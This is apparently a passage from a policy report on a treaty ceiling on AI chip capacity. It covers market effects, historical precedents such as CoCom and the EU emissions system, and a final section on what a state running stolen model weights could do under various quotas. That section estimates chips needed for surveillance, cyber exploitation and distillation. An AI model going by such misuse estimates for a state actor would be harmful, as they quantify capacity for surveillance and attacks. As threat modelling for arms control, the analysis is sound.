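Customers with the least to spend would drop out first. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) divides buyers into four groups by how strongly they react to prices. Independent developers react most, followed by people who use chatbots and then by businesses that have built AI into their software. Buyers who use inference for autonomous vehicles, industrial robots and medical diagnosis react least, because they need it continuously. The paper does not measure these differences, but *State of AI* observed the same contrast between hobbyists,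 who look for the cheapest model, and companies with critical tasks.

Epoch AI expects a similar division in a compute shortage even without a treaty. Businesses would pay more for the largest models, for example to write software, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Those users need not have worse AI than they do today, since small models improve quickly. University researchers and outside safety testers would have a harder time, because they need the largest models and have small budgets. A treaty body could reserve some capacity for them, but that would be its first exemption.

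### How a ceiling wears away

Chipmakers would lobby hardest against a freeze. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, as companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If chips last five years, maintaining a frozen stock of 20 million would take only about 4 million new ones a year, and the industry's sales would fall by around 70% from their 2025 level. Builders, power companies and the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would also lose business. Owners of existing chips would support the freeze, since every extra permit would reduce their profits from scarcity. Their support would help the ceiling survive, but it would also make the treaty look like a cartel.

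Exemptions are harder to resist than a general increase because each can have a good reason. Hospitals, universities and safety researchers all have a claim. If ten groups each won an exemption worth 3% of the ceiling, real capacity would be 30% above it. Governments would probably also ask to exempt their armed forces, whose chips worry rivals most. Friedman, a critic of Plan A, expects third countries to do the same on a larger scale. He argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and industrial rents before they cooperated.

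Companies can also change what they sell so that it falls outside the definition, as they have already done under US export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of technology controls in the Cold War and today, notes that Washington adjusted its chip thresholds in October 2023 because companies had found ways around the previous ones. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with the rules. Under a capacity ceiling, a manufacturer might sell AI processors as graphics cards or car computers, and its government would have little reason to object while prices were high.

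A company that cannot add chips at home can rent them abroad, as Chinese companies already do. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that on 16 November the United States announced rules to stop overseas data centres from using advanced AI chips to serve companies with headquarters in China. The United States could act because it controls exports of the chips. A treaty body would have to persuade the host country, which earns money from every data centre it admits.

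A government can also leave the treaty. Friedman reports that Plan A's designers see roughly a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. Plan A would let capacity grow enormously during that time. A treaty that froze capacity would put its members under much more commercial pressure, so its risk of collapse is probably higher, unless the freeze removes some other cause of collapse.

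Even a government that stays in the treaty may trade the limit for something else. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had allowed them again, reportedly because China had relaxed its own controls on critical minerals. The United States also withdrew its quotas on AI chip exports in May 2025, four months after issuing them.

### How commerce weakened CoCom

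From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom was an informal agreement whose members met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods. Any member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use.

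*Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its control list was narrow. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. The United States asked for many of them, and other members followed its example. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

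Some companies stopped asking for permission, and each violation made the next one easier to justify. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. It made the sale with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. France later defended its own sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

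Commerce was only part of the problem. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Philip Hanson, who wrote the authoritative study of the subject, nevertheless concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

An AI treaty could avoid some of CoCom's weaknesses. CoCom had no inspectors, and its members gave up sales to restrain a rival that had agreed to nothing. Under a ceiling, both rivals would accept limits, and each could demand that the other's exceptions end. But members would restrict the growth of their own economies, which would hurt more than losing some exports. CoCom's history suggests that a treaty body should publish every exception and count it towards the state's total, so members at least know how far the real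 limit has moved.

### How Europe's carbon limit survived

The European Union's Emissions Trading System has kept a quantity limit in force since 2005. It caps the carbon dioxide that power stations, factories and some transport may emit. Companies must hand in an allowance for each tonne, and they can buy and sell allowances.

Governments at first issued too many allowances in the EU's emissions trading system, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The recession after the 2008 financial crisis then reduced industrial output and left a surplus of about 2 billion allowances. The EU responded by postponing auctions, setting up a reserve that absorbs surplus allowances, and lowering the cap faster. In February 2023 the price briefly passed €100, more than 30 times its low of a decade earlier. By 2024, the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005.

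High allowance prices produced political pressure. In 2022 Poland's government called for the EU to suspend its emissions trading system, and the EU agreed to raise €20 billion for energy projects, partly by selling allowances ahead of schedule. But the cap stayed in place. European courts could enforce it, and a company that emitted more than its allowances covered had to pay €100 per excess tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still hand in the missing allowances. Industries that competed with foreign producers received many allowances free. Electricity companies also received free allowances at first, but they charged customers for them and made large windfall profits. From 2013 most of them had to buy allowances at auction, and the revenue gave governments a financial interest in keeping the system.

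Several of these features would suit an AI treaty, especially auctions and a fixed penalty that does not replace the obligation. Europe's experience is less reassuring about demand, because its cap never had to hold while demand grew tenfold a year. For much of the first decade the cap was higher than actual emissions and restrained hardly anyone. Power companies could later switch from coal to gas, wind or solar, whereas users of frontier AI have no equally good substitute for chips. The United States and China also lack a common court like the EU's.

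### Evidence that a ceiling could hold

Falling costs would protect many users from the rise in token prices. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* more cautiously puts the fall at more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

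Suppose a freeze makes an hour on a chip ten times as expensive, as in the example with an elasticity of one. If better models and software let a business do the same task with a ninth of the chip time, the task costs only 11% more than before. If the improvement is 900-fold, the cost falls by almost 99%. Some of the past decline in cost came from better chips and thinner profit margins, which a freeze would slow or reverse. Still, someone who only wants today's quality might hardly notice the ceiling after a year.

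But people tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that coding agents used an average of 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell. The paper could not establish how much of the increase was due to the lower price, because its estimates of the effect changed sign depending on the method. Whatever the cause, a nearly threefold increase in seven months would offset the entire software gain assumed in the price example.

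*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The figures come from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% chose "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that slightly fewer than half wanted it to make competing with China a high priority.

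The poll did not ask about a treaty or mention higher prices. It also took place two weeks after warnings about AI from people in the industry dominated the news, so some of the concern may fade. Even so, a politician who defended a ceiling would not initially be going against public opinion. The more immediate obstacle is President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. A ceiling that also bound China would answer that objection if he believed China would comply.

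Opposition to data centres gives some politicians a direct reason to limit construction. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a moratorium on building them. According to a summary quoted in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong discussion, the bill would also stop the United States from exporting advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, which would put pressure on other countries to adopt similar rules. But many local opponents object to a particular building or its effect on electricity bills, and would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere.

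AI industry leaders have also called for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed. By the end of the day, the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had already quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that governments would make international coordination a top priority.

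None of these statements was a call for fewer chips. Amodei wanted to slow gains in capability, and limits on research could do that while companies kept expanding their services to customers. In the same quarter, his company, Anthropic, spent more on compute than ever before. Its policy chief did call for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, but that would limit a rival country's capacity, not Anthropic's. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz doubts that companies will restrain themselves with so much money at stake, particularly if they are unsure what their competitors will do. A binding treaty would remove that uncertainty, so some companies might support a ceiling that they would never adopt alone.

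### When a limit is better than a tax

Governments could restrain AI capacity with a tax on each chip instead of a ceiling. If they knew exactly how much chips were worth to users, they could set either one to reach the same total. Because they do not, their errors would affect the number of chips under a tax, which fixes only the extra cost per chip, and the price of chips under a ceiling, which fixes the number.

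The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake costs more in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Applied to chips, his result depends on two slopes. Let *b* be the increase in the harm from one more chip for every million chips in use, and *c* the fall in its commercial value for every million. If *σ*² is the variance of the government's error about commercial value, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is

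*σ*² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²)

When *b* is larger than *c*, the expression is negative and the limit is better.

Suppose a government aims for 10 million chips, but each chip turns out to be worth $10,000 a year more than expected. In both cases below, the ideal response is to allow 12 million chips.

| | Harm rises steeply | Value falls steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of harm, *b* | $4,000 per million chips | $1,000 |
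| Slope of commercial value, *c* | $1,000 per million chips | $4,000 |
| Chips in use under a tax | 20 million | 12.5 million |
| Chips in use under a limit | 10 million | 10 million |
| Yearly loss from using the tax | $160 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Yearly loss from using the limit | $10 billion | $10 billion |

In the first case, companies pay the tax and build 8 million more chips than the government should allow. In the second, the tax lets capacity rise by nearly the right amount, while the limit needlessly holds back valuable uses.

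It is uncertain which case describes AI. If states can stop a breakout only while fleets stay below a particular size, harm jumps once they exceed it, and a limit is clearly better. But nobody knows that size to within a factor of 100, so the expected harm from another chip rises gradually over a very wide range. This weakens the case for an exact number.

A limit has two other advantages over a tax. Demand for AI may jump because models have become more capable, and those models would probably also be more dangerous. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a limit gains an advantage when the cost and benefit of a restriction rise together like this. A tax would let companies add the most chips just when the danger was growing. A tax also does little to restrain a government that buys chips itself, because it would be paying itself, so two rivals who want to restrict each other's fleets have to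 agree on numerical limits.

### Ceilings that adjust

A treaty can limit quantity and still let the limit change over time. The simplest method is to raise the ceiling on a schedule. An increase of 50% a year, for example, would give chipmakers some room to increase sales and let investors know future limits in advance. A treaty could instead index the ceiling to efficiency, lowering it whenever better software let each chip do more, so that a state's total output stayed constant. Under a third design, the treaty body would sell extra permits whenever scarcity pushed prices above an agreed level.

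With the same assumptions as before (tenfold demand growth, a threefold gain from software and an elasticity of one), these designs give very different results after two years:

| Design | Token price | Number of chips | Total token output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 11 times higher | Unchanged | 9 times higher |
| Ceiling rises 50% a year | 4.9 times | 2.25 times higher | 20 times |
| Ceiling fully indexed to efficiency | 100 times | Down to a ninth | Unchanged |
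| Valve opens when the price doubles | 2 times | 5.6 times higher | 50 times |

The schedule reduces safety at a known rate. One million H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 15 days. After two years of 50% annual growth, the larger fleet could do it in just over six days, and after five years it could do it in two days. Better algorithms would shorten these times further. Prices would still rise steeply at first, so the schedule would reduce commercial pressure without removing it. A faster schedule would reduce that pressure more, but at about 230% a year the ceiling would keep pace with the market and no longer constrain anyone.

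In theory, indexing is the safest of these designs. If training needs also fell threefold a year, only indexing would keep the breakout time at 15 days. But states would then have to switch off two-thirds of their chips every year, which few would accept. A partial index could lower the ceiling by only some of the measured gain. Any index would also give developers a reason to hide their best software, since publishing it would reduce the number of chips their country could run. Inspectors would then know less about what the permitted capacity could do.

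A valve protects customers best but gives up the most safety. In the example, it lets the number of chips grow more than fivefold in two years, because demand keeps pushing the price back to the trigger. Once it opens, an unlimited valve works like a tax. Its weakness is that it releases the most chips when AI is becoming most valuable. Several American states limit power-station emissions through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, and they avoid this problem by selling only a fixed reserve of extra allowances when prices are high. Once companies have bought the reserve, the price can rise again.

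An AI treaty could similarly limit sales through the valve to 10% of the ceiling each year. In the first year of the example, this would reduce the price increase from 3.3-fold to 3.0-fold, so it would help with a brief shortage much more than with sustained growth. Extra permits should also expire after a year, so that a temporary shortage doesn't permanently raise the ceiling. Companies would hesitate to buy chips for a one-year permit, but they could use older chips they had stored under the treaty's supervision.

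Periodic review lets governments use information they lack when they sign. They could raise the ceiling if inspections worked well, or lower it if models became more dangerous. Friedman wants agreements to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that states can reverse, and regular reviews would suit that approach. But states might build data centre shells, power lines and chip factories before each review and then argue that the facilities should not go unused. In the final months, a government could also threaten to block any agreement unless it received a larger quota.

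The stability of a fixed ceiling depends largely on what happens if a review fails. If the ceiling lapses, any state that wants more chips can remove the limit by refusing to agree. If the old ceiling stays in force, that state has to offer something in return for an increase or give notice that it will leave, which gives other governments time to respond. Two years' notice, as in the Washington Naval Treaty, would be risky for AI because a state could use the time to prepare its breakout. A shorter period would work only if the state had to keep admitting inspectors until its withdrawal took effect.

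A ceiling that rises on a modest schedule, has a small safety valve, and stays in force when reviews fail probably has the best chance of lasting. Even so, demand growth would need to slow within a few years. If demand grew tenfold a year while the ceiling rose 50% a year, tokens would be more than 50 times as expensive after five years, and no government has maintained a control under that much pressure. Limiting only research would put far less strain on a treaty because companies could keep selling more AI to customers, but each state's total capacity would keep rising.

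## What a ceiling would do to a state running a stolen frontier model

A state that steals a frontier model has skipped the training that most proposed treaties restrict, so its chips become the main limit on what it can do. It can't run the model without enough memory to hold a copy. Beyond that, how much work the model can do depends on how many chips the state can spare.

### What a thief gains

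RAND (2024) studied how AI companies should protect their models' weights, because the weights combine the results of all the computation, data and research behind a model. Someone who has them needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and chips for inference, which a treaty could restrict.

Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running it. For the price of the training run, a thief could produce more than 15 trillion tokens.

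RAND set out five levels of security and five classes of attacker, and said companies have to consider high-priority operations by governments. It concluded that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND did not address how to limit the harm after a theft, and a capacity ceiling might help with that.

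How much a ceiling helps depends on why the state wanted the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post its author calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a government would steal a model to sell the public access to it. The original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could recognise its own model if another country offered it as a service. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee is sceptical of that too, because models anyone can download may be only a couple of months behind.

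The stronger motives involve using the model privately. A government could remove the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. It could also steal an unreleased model and use it to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee thinks this could help a lagging country overtake the leaders.

### One copy fits under any plausible ceiling

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and have 1,280 GB of memory, so they could hold the model with 780 GB to spare.

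The spare memory would hold the stored results of conversations. By Epoch AI's figures, these take up about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, which comes to about 4.5 GB for 128,000 tokens. Sixteen H100s could therefore keep about 170 conversations of that length open, but they would be too slow to answer them all at 35 tokens per second.

Closed frontier models may be several times larger. Their developers rarely publish the sizes, but Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and newer models may be larger still. A model with 10 trillion weights at 8 bits each would need 10,000 GB of memory, or 125 H100s, which would cost about $4 million at the same price per chip.

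A group of 125 H100s is too big for MIRI's exemption for small groups of chips, so the state would have to declare it or hide it. A treaty would have to limit a country to fewer than 125 H100s to prevent it from running a single copy, and no national quota discussed so far is close to that small. Even the 27,000 H100-equivalents that the UAE would get under a population rule could run more than 200 copies.

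### How many agents a quota could run

With short prompts, a GB200 rack can serve about 11,400 simultaneous users at 35 tokens per second each, so 1,000 racks can serve about 11 million.

Agents need longer prompts. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI's world total is 500 million tokens per second, or about 10,400 for each of the 48,000 racks. That is enough for about 300 agents per rack, or 300,000 on 1,000 racks.

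The 72,000 chips in those racks equal about 180,000 H100s by 8-bit speed. The same ratios give these results for other quotas, if a state used all of its chips for the stolen model:

| Ceiling in H100-equivalents | Short-prompt streams | Long-context agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (about the quota for a Tier 2 country in the 2025 US rule) | 3.2 million | 83,000 |
| 180,000 (1,000 racks) | 11 million | 300,000 |
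| 2 million (about China's estimated holdings) | 127 million | 3.3 million |
| 10 million | 630 million | 17 million |

A ceiling would slow a state's work without limiting how much it could eventually do. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, the state would need a year to finish what it could do in nine days with 2 million. That delay could matter a great deal in a war or a diplomatic crisis, but a patient government might accept it.

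The agent figures are for a model the size of Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs customers 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost, so GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run. At that cost, 1,000 racks could run about 80,000 agents.

A real bill leads to a similar estimate. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent program OpenClaw, ran 100 of OpenAI's coding agents for 30 days at a cost of $1.3 million. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, this is about $13,000 per agent per month, or about $3,000 with cheaper settings. If half of that is margin and an H100-equivalent costs $15,000 a year, as in the earlier price examples, each agent used 1.2 to 5.2 H100-equivalents.

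The same agents also support Epoch AI's assumptions about how agents behave. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. On average, each agent made a request of about 79,000 tokens every 34 seconds. Epoch AI's long-context user would make a request of 129,000 tokens every 29 seconds.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from the supply of memory instead. They calculated that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

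Artificial Analysis' agent benchmark, run on that cheaper model, gives the highest number of agents per chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents on each GB300. As NVIDIA notes, the agents in the test alternate between reasoning and using tools, so the chip can work for one agent while another waits for a tool. At that rate, Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million chips, which implies one to five of today's best agents on each.

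| Basis of the estimate | Agents on 72,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token prompts | 300,000 |
| The same, at GPT-5.5's estimated running cost | 80,000 |
| Steinberger's bill | 35,000 to 150,000 |
| Li and Bye, today's best models | 72,000 to 360,000 |
| GB300 benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.1 million |

For a frontier model, a range of 35,000 to 360,000 agents seems reasonable. The estimates behind this range share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

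The number of agents a state could run under a ceiling also depends on the type of chip. In the same benchmark, an H200 ran only 1.4 agents. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, 180,000 H200s and 72,000 GB300s have the same total, but the H200s could run only about 250,000 agents, while the GB300s could run 4.1 million. Under a ceiling based on arithmetic speed, a thief that could buy the newest racks could therefore run about 16 times as many agents as one limited to H200s.

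### Which uses a ceiling would restrict

These illustrative cases show how many chips each use might take. The rows for agents and surveillance assume a model the size of Kimi K2.6, and a larger model would need several times as many chips.

| Use of the stolen model | H100-equivalents needed | Would 50,000 be too few? | Would 2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons study with 1,000 agents | 600 | No | No |
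| Reading the daily text of 100 million people | 1,100 | No | No |
| 100 cyber jobs a day at $1,000 each | 2,400 | No | No |
| Agents for 1,000 heavy-using AI researchers | 85,000, plus experiments | Yes | Depends on the experiments |
| An agent watching each of 1 million people | 600,000 | Yes | No |
| Matching the hours of 100 million knowledge workers | 14 million | Yes | Yes |

**Cyber operations and weapons studies.** Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At $15,000 a year for an H100-equivalent, $1,000 pays for one chip for 24 days. A state could therefore run 100 such jobs every day on about 2,400 chips, less than 5% of the small quota. A frontier model might cost more per job, but the quota would cover 100 jobs a day even at 20 times the cost.

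The resources a weapons study would need are much less certain. A thousand agents working around the clock would need about 600 H100-equivalents, but laboratories, materials and testing would probably delay the project long before a shortage of chips did. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) raises a related difficulty for any policy based on compute. Compression and better agent software have given models that need few resources abilities that once required frontier systems. A state might not need a stolen model at all for the most dangerous small projects.

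**AI research.** The ceiling starts to matter here. OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 of inference a day, which would occupy about seven H100-equivalents if half of the price is again counted as margin. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses $7,000 a day, which would occupy about 85. A state with 1,000 researchers would need 7,300 H100-equivalents to run their agents at the median rate and 85,000 at the 90th-percentile rate.

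The need is also growing. If the state's use grew at the pace reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the median figure would pass 50,000 after three months. This pace can't last long, but a small quota would fill up early.

Agents also need chips for the experiments they design. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, and that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its available compute also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not explain all of the increase.

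Tadepalli's formula can be used to estimate roughly how a ceiling would affect research speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research and development. With 50,000 chips and the same amount of labour, a state would make software progress at about 28% of OpenAI's pace. If agents did all the labour, and fewer chips meant fewer agents, its pace would be about 6% of OpenAI's. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes AI research five times faster, but the thief would get the full benefit only if it could run as many agents and experiments as the developer.

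With a quota of 2 million, a government that put every chip into research would have more than twice what OpenAI was using for research at the end of 2025. The ceiling would no longer be the obstacle, but the government would still need researchers and methods as good as OpenAI's.

**Mass surveillance** can take little compute or an enormous amount. Suppose a country has 100 million people and each produces 20,000 tokens a day in messages, posts and transcribed calls. The state would have to process about 23 million tokens per second, which six or seven GB200 racks could do. It could also have a small model read everything and send only suspicious passages to the stolen one. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that the Chinese security apparatus has already adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for mass surveillance.

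Following people continuously takes much more compute. If the state assigned one long-context agent to each of a million people, it would need about 600,000 H100-equivalents. To cover all 100 million people, it would need 60 million H100-equivalents. A ceiling could therefore prevent the most intensive surveillance, but a state with a very small quota could still search everyone's messages for dissent.

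A ceiling would most restrict a state's use of the model across its whole economy, which is also the use most like ordinary commerce. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Matching their hours would take about 24 million agents running nonstop, which would need about 14 million H100-equivalents. With 2 million H100-equivalents, a state could match the hours of only about 14 million workers. Equal hours do not mean equal output, because agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

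### What one large Chinese data centre could do

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its operational capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

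Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a current capital cost of $6.4 billion for the site and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. This is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, three times the average for the world's AI chips. Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

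The Horinger site could run about 134,000 long-context agents on a model the size of Kimi K2.6 if its chips served as many agents per unit of arithmetic speed as GB200 racks do. The number would be closer to 8,000 if they did only as well by that measure as the H200 in the GB300 benchmark. The true figure may be in between because Huawei links its chips into large servers.

Even 8,000 agents would be enough for several weapons studies or a large team of hackers. But Horinger alone could not run an AI research programme on the scale of OpenAI's and would fall far short of supporting China's economy. The gap with Colossus 2 is therefore useful for judging how widely China could use a stolen model, but it is a poor guide to the danger from a small secret project.

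A national ceiling of 50,000 would force China to shut down everything outside Horinger and more than a third of Horinger itself. A ceiling of 2 million would not require any shutdowns on the estimates used here, and Huawei's low output would limit China more than the treaty did, at least initially. The ceiling would matter more later if Huawei expanded or the United States sold China more chips.

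### Why a ceiling might restrict a thief more than these figures suggest

The calculations assume that the state can use all of its chips for the stolen model. In practice, companies and public services would already be using most of them. Without a ceiling, the government could buy more chips, but if the country had already reached its ceiling, the government would have to take capacity from those existing users.

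A high token price would make this expensive. In the earlier one-year freeze example, an H100-equivalent earned $150,000 a year. Taking 85,000 of them for AI research would cost the economy almost $13 billion a year in lost revenue, compared with about $1.3 billion at the old rate of $15,000. Large cuts to commercial services would also attract attention, a problem for a government trying to hide a theft.

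The government could limit the disruption by cutting off free users first, as DeepSeek did when it ran short of capacity. It could also run the stolen model on chips where officials already used a weaker domestic one, without displacing any private customers. A government that expected a war might not care much about lost revenue. The need to displace customers probably discourages a long research programme more than a short operation.

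A stolen model's advantage also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. If that gap holds, a state that stole a newly released model would stay ahead of what the public could download for only about half a year. An unreleased model would give it a longer lead. In either case, a low ceiling would reduce how much the state could do with the model before that lead disappeared.

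But a treaty that slowed training would also make a stolen model become outdated more slowly. If developers stopped releasing better models for five years, the stolen model would remain at the frontier throughout, and better agent software might make it more useful than it was on the day of the theft. A capacity ceiling or stronger security around the weights therefore matters more under a treaty that limits training.

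The thief may also lack the methods used to make the model. Banerjee notes that weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer trained it. The model might reveal more if the developer trained it on internal documents and it could answer questions about them, but a commenter on the post doubts that current models could reveal much this way.

Without those methods, the state could use and modify the stolen model but might struggle to build a better one. Its experts would have to rediscover the missing techniques through experiments, which would require chips. Banerjee also thinks that anyone capable of stealing the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets, so other governments shouldn't count on this limitation.

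### Why it might restrict a thief less

The state could get more work from the same quota by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one and using that for all routine work. This could greatly reduce the hardware it needs. In Li and Bye's estimates, the same hardware runs 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on today's best models. At 57.5 agents per GB300, the 24 million agents in the economy-wide example would need only about a million H100-equivalents, instead of 14 million.

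The smaller model would do worse on some of the hardest tasks, so the state would probably keep the original for those. Training the smaller model would also use some of the state's capacity for a while. Still, a state with 2 million H100-equivalents could go from matching a small part of the hours worked by American knowledge workers to exceeding their total.

CNAS describes several ways to use a stronger model in training:

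- to write examples and solutions for the new model to learn from
- to supply its step-by-step reasoning
- to remove errors and duplicates from other training data
- to grade the new model's answers

American companies hide much of their models' reasoning from customers to make copying harder. A government that had stolen the weights would see all of that reasoning, and no company could cut off its access.

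Distillation also works without stolen weights, and CNAS is mainly concerned with that case. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these came to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training that taught its R1 model to imitate good answers. If the three companies split Lambert's total equally, each would have 8 to 21 times as much. CNAS calls the difference "orders of magnitude", which is too strong.

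CNAS argues that such copying spares Chinese developers' own chips because American companies do the inference, but the saving is probably modest. A single GB200 rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 could generate 400 billion tokens in about 12 days. A larger model would take longer, but would still use very little of a national quota. The greater benefit is access to answers from a model that the copier does not have. A ceiling would do almost nothing to prevent distillation by a state that has already stolen the weights.

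How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is uncertain. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract reasoning, which might be a sign of distillation or just reflect what their developers chose to work on. CNAS's main reason for inferring that distillation helps is that capable companies put so much effort into it. That effort is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but it doesn't provide a figure that a treaty body could use.

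Newer chips would let the state get even more inference from its quota, nearly 80% more in a year under a FLOP/s ceiling, according to Li's figures. It could run more copies of the same stolen weights each year without another theft.

Undeclared chips are a more serious problem after a theft than before it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, so without a stolen model it would be little use to a secret frontier project. With a stolen model, it could start running thousands of agents as soon as someone loaded the weights. At GB200-like efficiency, it could run about 16,500 agents on a model the size of Kimi K2.6, or about 4,400 on one as demanding to run as GPT-5.5 is estimated to be.

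Inspectors may be unable to find a site with 10,000 chips, and it would barely change an estimate of a large country's total. A state already at its ceiling of 10 million chips would exceed it by only 0.1% if it hid 10,000 more. Those chips would be enough for a government that wants a few thousand agents to work on weapons or cyber operations.
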